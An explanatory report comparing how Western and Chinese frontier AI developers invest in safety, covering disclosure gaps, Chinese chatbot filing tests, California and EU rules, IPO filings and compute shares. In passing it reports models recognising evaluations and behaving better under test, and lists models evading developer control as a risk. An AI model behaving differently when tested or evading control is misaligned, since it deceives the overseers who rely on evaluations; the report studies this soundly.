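# Safety Investment by Western and Chinese Frontier AI Developers: How It Is Compared and What the Evidence Shows

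## What counts as safety investment and which developers are compared

Frontier developers are the small number of companies in the United States, Europe and China that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. These models are behind today's chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer spends on keeping its models from causing harm. This work includes studying how models go wrong, testing them before release, and training them to refuse dangerous requests. It is hard to tell whether Western developers invest more than Chinese ones, and by how much, because no developer appears to publish a safety budget that outsiders could compare with another's.

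Companies' own disclosures seldom help to measure safety investment. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, divides the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. Safety is not a separate category and is presumably spread across all four. Even this breakdown is unavailable for most other developers because, as Epoch AI notes, companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing power. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring scorecard in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey that asked, among other things, how many technical staff worked on their safety teams. Five replied, and only Z.ai gave a number (more than ten). Developers are also becoming less open in general. Stanford HAI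 (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

### The developers

The comparison mainly concerns six Western and five Chinese companies. They differ in size, ownership, how close they are to the frontier and whether they make their models freely available. Any of these differences can be mistaken for a difference in how careful they are about safety.

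Anthropic, the young company that makes the Claude models, spent close to $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets anyone download some of its smaller models but not its best ones. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models inside a social media business. Alphabet and Meta are among four American companies whose announced AI spending for 2026 totals $650 billion, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and spending on a safety team of any plausible size would be too small to see in their accounts. Elon Musk's xAI is close to the frontier. In December 2025 its best model shared first place with those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes,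 so a weak model does not explain why the Future of Life Institute finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Mistral, a French company, is further from the frontier but is the top European developer, and the institute deliberately covers at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

Alibaba differs from the other four Chinese developers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a well-resourced company whose own cloud business lets it maintain the Qwen family of models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are short of computing power and concentrate on a single flagship. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade in April 2026, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong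 Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not listed, and the institute grades neither Moonshot nor MiniMax, so there is less evidence on Moonshot than the quality of its models would warrant.

Any list of developers to compare is a little arbitrary, partly because companies known for other products also train large AI models. Epoch AI counts ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the six most notable Chinese AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

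The two groups differ in revenue and openness, and these differences affect nearly every later comparison. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, while most of the top American models do not. In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

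Whether a developer releases a model's weights affects what safety work is possible. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, users can run private copies without these controls and retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them on biological and cyber tasks to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make them. It said it skipped that test for GPT-5.5 because it does not release that model's weights. Counting tests per model would therefore make OpenAI seem more careful with gpt-oss, even though the two kinds of release call for different tests.

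### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Researchers have no budgets to compare, so they use input, output and outcome measures. Input measures cover the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to safety. Output measures cover what those resources produce, such as research papers, evaluations and published policies. Outcome measures cover how the released model behaves, such as how often it helps with a request it should refuse.

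These three measures are only loosely connected, so one cannot substitute for another. Thirty safety researchers may produce thirty papers or none, depending on whether their employer lets them publish. A published policy may describe the company's daily practice, or it may be a document that one person wrote in a week before a summit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice in its own index.

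A model's good behaviour is weak evidence of its developer's safety effort, even though outcomes are what everybody cares about in the end. The developer may have copied a competitor's methods, or the model may be too weak to do much damage. Alibaba, for example, looks passable on outcomes but negligent on outputs. The institute's reviewers found that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks, but the company had published no safety framework, the document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Neither finding shows how much Alibaba spends on safety.

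Outcome measures are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test will get a better score than it deserves. The benchmarks also cover only some harms. The Future of Life Institute wants readers to treat them as a floor because they omit harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm.

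### Which safety

Even if a developer published its safety budget, readers would still need to know what the money was for. Frontier safety is work on severe risks, such as a model that helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or one that escapes human control. Content safety is work to stop a model producing illegal, offensive or politically prohibited material. Every developer does some content safety. OpenAI, for example, tests how its models handle long conversations with users in distress. Chinese law makes content safety a condition of doing business, and its political restrictions have no real Western counterpart.

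The difference matters because a Chinese company could honestly report heavy spending on safety while doing almost nothing about severe risks. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes something close to this. It finds that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that the authorities they comply with care mainly about information security and content. Official testing is beginning to widen. A state-backed Chinese institute launched a safety benchmark in 2024 that covered content, resistance to attack and applications, and it added frontier risks in February 2026, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

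Language makes the sorting harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) defines safety as whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security as whether threats in its surroundings will harm the system. A self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian has a safety problem if its software is not good enough, and a security problem if an attacker has tampered with the software. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a new emphasis on crime and national security, but the usual Chinese translation of both names is the same. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, wants engineers to adopt a separate word for security, *anbao*, but admits that laws and standards have already fixed the old usage.

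The ambiguity of the Chinese word *anquan* makes it harder to compare companies' safety investment. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the word can cover anything from extreme risks to cybersecurity to the policing of political content. Alibaba, for example, has in effect told the public that both the team that builds Qwen and the company's security team look after safety. The security team's title doesn't show how many of its members protect servers and customer data, work that a company with no AI models would also need. The China Media Project (2025) also warns that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety is in key respects unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

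However, *anquan* does not always mean censorship. A major Communist Party document of July 2024 called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the Party had large-scale threats in mind, although it was unclear which ones.

Safety work also overlaps with ordinary product development, at Chinese and Western companies alike. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. The same process makes a model more helpful, more polite and more likely to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. A model that insults customers or explains how to make explosives is a bad product, so even a company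 with no interest in safety would fund much of this training. The Future of Life Institute's survey therefore separates "immediate product safety", which covers such training, filters and defences against users who try to trick the model, from forward-looking research into how models work and how they might come to deceive people. Z.ai classified its whole team under immediate product safety.

The definition of safety work can affect a comparison more than any other factor. For example, a company with 20 people on forward-looking safety research and 80 who train the model to be both useful and well behaved could report in good faith that it has 20 safety staff, 100, or any number in between.

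Charitable funding raises a similar question. When the institute asked OpenAI whether it had a plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, the company's answer included a $25 billion commitment by its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, to curing disease and to "AI resilience". Some of that money will pay for independent safety testing and research. But adding the full sum to the company's own safety investment would badly inflate the figure, because the money also funds medicine and comes from the foundation.

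### Compared with what

Even with agreed definitions and honest accounts, the ranking of developers would depend on whether safety spending is measured as a total or as a share of budget. For example, suppose Firm A spends 100 on safety out of a budget of 5,000, and Firm B spends 10 out of 200. A spends ten times as much as B, but B spends a larger share of its budget (5%, compared with 2% for A).

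The share of a developer's investment that goes to safety gives some indication of its priorities, while the absolute amount gives some indication of how much safety work it can do. The absolute amount matters because many safety tasks cost roughly the same for any developer. For example, a controlled trial of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology is no cheaper for a small company than for a large one.

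The comparison also depends on which spending the total includes. Suppose A spends 4,000 of its 5,000 on running its models for customers, and B spends 40 of its 200. Measured against research and development alone, A's safety spending is 100 of 1,000, or 10%, and B's is 10 of 160, or a little over 6%. A now ranks ahead of B again, although neither firm has changed what it does. In October 2023, a group of prominent scientists used this base when they called on major technology companies to devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, as Sheehan stresses, Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. By that standard, A should be spending 333 on safety and B 53, far more than either does.

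Because of the gap in revenue, a Chinese start-up could devote the same share of its resources to safety as OpenAI and still have only a small fraction of the staff and computing power for that work. Several people the Asia Society spoke to in Shanghai argued that American restrictions on chip exports can undermine safety by leaving Chinese labs with less computing power for testing. The argument is convenient for anyone who wants the restrictions lifted, but it may be partly true.

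A third way to compare developers is to ask whether their safety work is enough for the danger their models pose, regardless of budget. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, applies this standard when he complains that companies have abandoned promises to release systems only with safety measures "appropriate for their capability levels". Because the effort needed depends on the danger, a company with a weak model may spend almost nothing and still do enough, and the company with the most dangerous model may be reckless even if it outspends everyone else. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks for them, so Anthropic needs stronger precautions than a company whose model cannot do this.

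Probably the most important measure is whether a developer's precautions are adequate for its models' capabilities. Less capable models need fewer precautions, which seems to favour the Chinese developers. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. But that lag is short, and a developer cannot recall open weights once people have copied them, so its precautions have to be adequate for whatever users later manage to do with the model.

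It is difficult to judge whether a developer's safety spending is proportionate to the danger of its models, because measuring that danger is itself part of safety investment. Developers measure it with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an analysis by Siddiqui and colleagues of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that American labs define and test for such capabilities, while Chinese labs acknowledge the practice but have not systematically adopted it. If a developer does not run these tests, its low spending may look proportionate even though nobody has measured the danger.

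## What the law makes developers test and publish

Outsiders rely mainly on what a developer publishes to learn whether it has measured the danger of its models, and what it publishes depends partly on the law. Chinese law requires companies to test a chatbot at length before offering it to the public. The tests mostly cover objectionable content, and the results go to the regulator. California requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. A company in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco could therefore do identical safety work and leave very different public records.

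### Before a Chinese chatbot goes public

China built its regime on earlier rules for online content. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices what people post online. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to the country's AI rules, from March 2022 a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file the algorithm with the CAC and assess its security. From 15 August 2023, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applied both duties to chatbots and other generative AI services with the same potential influence.

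The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They place no obligations on a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house, however dangerous the model is. Releasing the weights may not trigger them either. Chinese legal scholars, writing in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, described the country's regulation as exempting research and the open-sourcing of models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A developer that also runs a public chatbot still has to file, but only for the chatbot.

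The measures list what providers must avoid but don't explain how to test for it. The detail is in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It names 31 risks. Eight fall under "core socialist values", including pornography and incitement to subversion. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

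The developer starts with its training data, sampling each source before collecting from it. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering the rest, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% of these must be free of all 31 risks. Software then helps to check at least a tenth of the whole collection, and 98% of the material checked must pass.

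To test the model, the developer next writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every risk, draws at least 1,000 of them and checks the model's answers by hand, with a list of forbidden keywords and with a classifier (a program trained to recognise bad answers). At least 90% of the answers must pass each check. TC260 also sets a minimum number of questions for each risk. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the "socialist values" and discrimination groups, so the test leans heavily towards content safety.

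In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another 300 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

The developer may run the assessment itself or hire another party to do it. For an in-house assessment, three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal side. The company submits the report when it files. AI Safety in China notes that it also submits material such as its keyword list and test questions. A failed item does not automatically invalidate the report, because TC260 allows the conclusion that a company has "partially met" the requirements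 if the company explains why.

Filing has become routine. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) distinguishes it from registration, a lighter procedure for applications that call a model another company has filed. By the end of June 2026, companies had filed 988 services and registered 598 applications. Six months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). With so many services filed, a filing does little to distinguish a careful frontier developer from other companies that offer chatbots.

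After launch, TC260 wants developers to update the keyword list every week and the test questions every month, and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. A Chinese company could fairly count the cost of this work as safety investment. One standard came close to setting a minimum for such investment. It covers data annotation, the human labelling behind much of a model's training, and a draft would have required 30% of annotations to concern safety. The final version lowered this to 3%, with at least 200 examples for each risk.

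Severe risks get far less attention. The 2024 document had a single sentence on them, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It had no accompanying test or pass mark. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 covers the same 31 risks but omits that sentence. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but AI Safety in China describes it as a requirement in practice, because companies need the paperwork to file.

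The public sees little of the outcome. The CAC announces which services have completed the procedure, and providers must tell users about a service's limitations and summarize the models behind it. Neither the measures nor TC260's 2024 document requires a company to publish its test results. Officials and others who take part in the assessments must keep commercial secrets, but that clause does not stop a company from publishing its own scores.

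Enforcement also pushes developers to focus on content safety. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, finds that penalties across China mainly concern unsafe content and failures to file. In Shanghai, platforms working under the regulator's guidance had taken down more than 2,700 offending AI agents by June 2025. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, reports that a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. This enforcement gives developers good reason to spend on content filters, but much less reason to fund a study of whether their models help beginners make pathogens.

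### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials have talked much more about severe risks since 2024, but most of this talk has not yet led to legal requirements for developers. For example, the Cybersecurity Law was amended in October 2025 to add an article on AI, under which the state will support research, improve ethics guidelines and monitor risks more closely. The article is in a chapter on what the state will promote, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers.

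TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is also non-binding. It covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the work that followed. A third edition, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). These frameworks show developers what the authorities worry about, and perhaps what a later rule will contain.

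Several of the new binding duties concern familiar harms. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules issued that month require most network operators to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. TC260's accompanying guide to AI emergencies mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control. A regulation on AI companions, in force since July 2026, bans virtual partners for minors.

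The ethics rules of April 2026 may matter more for frontier safety, because they apply to research as well as to public services. They require companies, universities and institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before work begins, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. In the draft, these included research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, and the final text changed little. Two official bodies plan to write standards for assessing ethical risks. Until those exist, it is hard to tell whether committees will require dangerous-capability tests or only paperwork.

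A binding requirement looks most likely for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, calls the planned standard the first of its kind in the world.

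In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety, a subject it had previously handled in a group that also covered quantum computing and other technologies. The chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that tests models for severe risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and explored whether countries might recognise each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more practical. They included agents, companion apps, guardrails, data security, a scheme for classifying applications and a way to rate companies' security, but not a test of whether models help with biological weapons.

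A general AI law could change much of this, but China does not have one yet. In July 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up the drafting. Three groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts, and the two older groups have written about extreme risks. Articles in state media had argued in April 2026 that conditions were not ripe and that a single law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

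### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so developers' duties to test and publish come from state laws. A December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, although it may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. A violation can bring a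 fine of up to $1 million, a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, but these summaries are not public. China's 2023 measures have no such requirement because they exempt anything that a company does not offer to the public.

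New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law, and nearly identical in places. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It too will require large developers to publish and carry out a framework, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, so it cannot explain any difference between documents that companies published before that summer.

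The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. Signatories commit to writing a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. The framework must cover the same kinds of severe risk as SB 53, plus harmful manipulation of people, and define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached.

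Signatories do not have to publish most of this paperwork. They send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. In this respect the European system is closer to China's than to California's, although European officials receive evidence about severe risks and Chinese officials mostly about content.

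Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that month, and its original timetable allowed the Commission to fine providers of those models from August 2026. In July 2026, as Mills reports, the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules cover uses such as hiring and medical devices and are in a different part of the Act.

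The non-profit METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework that marks which passages derive from the EU Code and which from SB 53. A company can largely cover both with one document. A framework from 2026 is weaker evidence of a Western developer's own priorities than one from 2023, when companies wrote them voluntarily. Anyone who discounts Chinese content testing as mere compliance has the same reason to discount a Californian framework.

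### Whether Western law reaches Chinese developers

Some of these legal requirements probably apply to Chinese developers on paper. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer by the computing power used to train its models (more than 10^26 operations) and by annual revenue (more than $500 million, including affiliates), regardless of nationality. Alibaba easily meets the revenue test, so its position depends on how much computing power it has used on a single model, which outsiders can only estimate. Smaller Chinese developers may fall below one or both thresholds. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

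The EU's AI Act reaches further, applying to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Its exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. None of the five Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories, so any with a sufficiently capable model in Europe would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

There is little sign that either law has changed what Chinese developers publish. Alibaba has not published a safety framework, which could be because it considers itself outside both laws or because nobody has yet pressed it to publish one.

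Chinese rules produce no information about the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no reason to file there. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break its rules. Even if the CAC published the filings it holds, they would include no test results from either company to compare with those of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

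### How to read silence

If a researcher finds no evidence that a company has tested whether its model can help with cyberattacks, the company may not have run the test, or it may have run it and not published the result. The second explanation is more likely if companies in that country rarely publish the results of such tests.

In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B each have 200 developers, and half of the developers in each country run the test. Of those, 90% publish the result in A, where the law favours disclosure, compared with 30% in B.

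In country A, 90 developers publish and 110 stay silent. Ten of the silent developers ran the test, so the chance that a silent developer ran it is about 9%. In country B, 30 developers publish and 170 stay silent. Seventy of the silent developers ran the test, so the chance is about 41%. A researcher who counted publications would find three times as much testing in A as in B, although 100 developers ran the test in each country.

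The illustration assumes that companies in both countries are equally likely to test, which favors country B, because a law that makes companies describe their tests in public also pushes them to run some. Suppose 80% of developers in A and 20% in B run the test, with the same publication rates as before. In A, 16 of the 56 silent developers ran it, or about 29%. In B, 28 of 188 did, or about 15%. Silence is now a stronger sign of no testing in B than in A, even though B's companies are still more secretive. Knowing that Chinese companies publish less is therefore not enough to interpret their silence. A researcher also needs some idea of how many run the tests, which the missing documents would have shown.

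*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not disclose the evaluations. A developer that publishes no test results may therefore still have run tests. This single case does not show how common private testing is, and an unpublished test is less useful to others because nobody outside the company can check its quality.

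Chinese developers' silence should arguably also count against them. No rule described here forbids them from publishing tests for severe risks, and publishing a test takes little work compared with running it. A company with a reassuring result would normally want customers and foreign governments to see it. But a worrying result could bring trouble from regulators at home and suspicion abroad, so the silent companies may include some that tested carefully and got worrying results. Western companies have the same incentive to publish selectively wherever the law leaves them a choice.

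The significance of a developer's silence also depends on the date and the kind of information. Before 2026, an American developer that published no safety framework was breaking at most a voluntary promise. A large one that publishes none today is breaking a California law, SB 53, so a missing framework is more informative about that developer than about a Chinese company with no such duty. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their safety budgets or the size of their safety teams, so the absence of those figures is as hard to interpret for an American company as for a Chinese one.

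## Financial filings and safety staff numbers

Securities law makes developers disclose more than AI law does, at least about money. Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish detailed accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did Anthropic before it listed in the United States that October. OpenAI has also filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). The filings give a fair idea of how much each company could spend on safety, but the figures that analysts and reporters have drawn from them do not include a safety budget. Staff numbers are a more direct measure of safety work, but most developers choose not to publish them.

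### What Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed

ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* reviews both companies' Hong Kong prospectuses (Zhipu is now called Z.ai). It covers customers, government grants, computing suppliers and the companies' ideas about human-level AI, but gives no figure for safety spending at either company. Denain and Wu's (2026) Epoch AI study of computing costs, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, uses the same prospectuses and also gives no safety figure. The lack of a figure is not necessarily evasion, because company accounts usually sort costs into broad functions such as research, sales and administration, and most safety work would fall under research.

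The prospectuses do show what each company spent on computing power for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu compare these sums with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Computing costs for R&D | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | January to December 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Prospectus, outside suppliers' fees only |
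| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Prospectus |

OpenAI's figure is about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's. The real gap with Z.ai could be a little smaller, because the fees leave out equipment that Z.ai owns or leases. But OpenAI's year ended six to nine months before the others', and its spending was growing fast, so the gap would probably be wider if the figures covered the same months.

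Final training runs for released models took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing costs, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's, though Denain and Wu attach wide error margins to all three figures. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Computing for safety research is presumably part of that remainder, mixed in with much larger amounts of ordinary research.

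Even so, the Chinese companies' computing budgets limited how much they could have spent on safety. At 5% of R&D computing spending, OpenAI would have spent $250 million on safety, Z.ai $11 million and MiniMax $7 million. Z.ai could not have matched OpenAI's $250 million even by stopping all its other research.

A company behind the frontier may not need to match the leaders' safety investment. Denain and Wu point out that such a company can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the costly experimentation. That should apply to safety methods too, as long as the leaders publish them. Learning from the leaders helps much less with testing, because every developer has to test its own model.

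Some safety costs fall outside R&D. MiniMax outsources its content moderation, so a count of safety staff on its payroll would not include the people who do this work. Z.ai earns part of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, which public-sector clients prefer for privacy. Telecommunications companies and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of the revenue from these installations in the first nine months of 2025. A client that runs the model itself presumably also pays for some of the monitoring, a cost that would not appear in Z.ai's accounts.

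ChinaTalk finds that Z.ai uses its prospectus to present itself as the only major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety in the international sense. This claim has some basis, since Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But Z.ai also chose to list in Hong Kong rather than on a mainland exchange to attract foreign investors, who may find a focus on safety appealing.

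MiniMax's largest source of revenue is its companion app Talkie, called Xingye in China, which had about 20 million monthly users in the same nine months. In its prospectus, the company acknowledges some legal risk from misuse of the app but is otherwise optimistic about a future in which everyone has an AI companion. Protecting users from harmful attachments may be the most urgent safety work for such a company, but a measure of frontier safety spending would not include it.

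### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

Figures for OpenAI's total R&D spending come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the company spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power, received $10.59 billion of the 2025 sum. Jacobs also gives sales and marketing costs, which rose to $5.73 billion in 2025, but no figure for safety spending.

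If OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, computing made up 64% of its total R&D spending that year. Dividing a safety budget by computing costs alone would therefore overstate safety's share of R&D, perhaps by half or more.

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters reviewed it in September. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, but did not disclose what it spends on safety research. The company published its prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, lists ten main takeaways from the public version, none of which is a safety budget.

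thezvi's complaint is that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, so that it looks as much as possible like a normal company. Outsiders usually suspect developers of exaggerating their safety work. In a prospectus the temptation may run the other way, because investors could see safety as money that earns nothing. A company's account of its safety effort probably depends a good deal on whether it is writing for regulators or for shareholders.

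The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor measure of how much it spends on safety or how seriously it takes the risks. Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned, and a company that expects more lawsuits will write more. Anthropic gave about 80 of the 261 main pages in its draft filing to risk factors, or 31%. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave about 38 of 277, or 14%. Some of Anthropic's warnings are still informative. For example, it told investors that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

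Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Money now looks like the least scarce of these. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, while its total operating expenses for all of 2025 were $12.65 billion. Computing power, which accounted for $7.33 billion of those expenses, is harder to get, and Anthropic expects its supply to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. How a developer divides its computing power may therefore be better evidence of its priorities than a dollar figure.

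The accounts also don't record money lost to delays as safety spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and depends on new models to attract customers, so even a short delay could cost it more than a large safety team does in a year.

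### Computing power for safety

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work had taken up about 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week, 13 to 20 July. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. The publication also covers how much of Anthropic's research AI now does and how well people oversee it.

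Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate. The company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that it also left out the computing power that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic adds that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model. For example, a team of ten might spend months studying the inner workings of a small model on a handful of chips. Their share of the computing power would round to zero, even though their salaries would be a real investment in safety.

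The figures may also err in the other direction. Anthropic picked the week and did the sorting itself, and a single week can be unusual, for instance if a big safety experiment is running. The company plans to let outside evaluators working inside it monitor figures like these, which would help.

Like staff counts, the share of computing power that a company reports for safety depends heavily on how it classifies work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research, with 6 going to work that improves only safety, 20 to work that improves safety and capability equally, and 74 to work that improves only capability. Under Anthropic's rule, its safety share is 6%. A competitor that did the same work but counted the mixed category as safety would report 26%. 凤凰网 notes that laboratories still have no common method for such comparisons.

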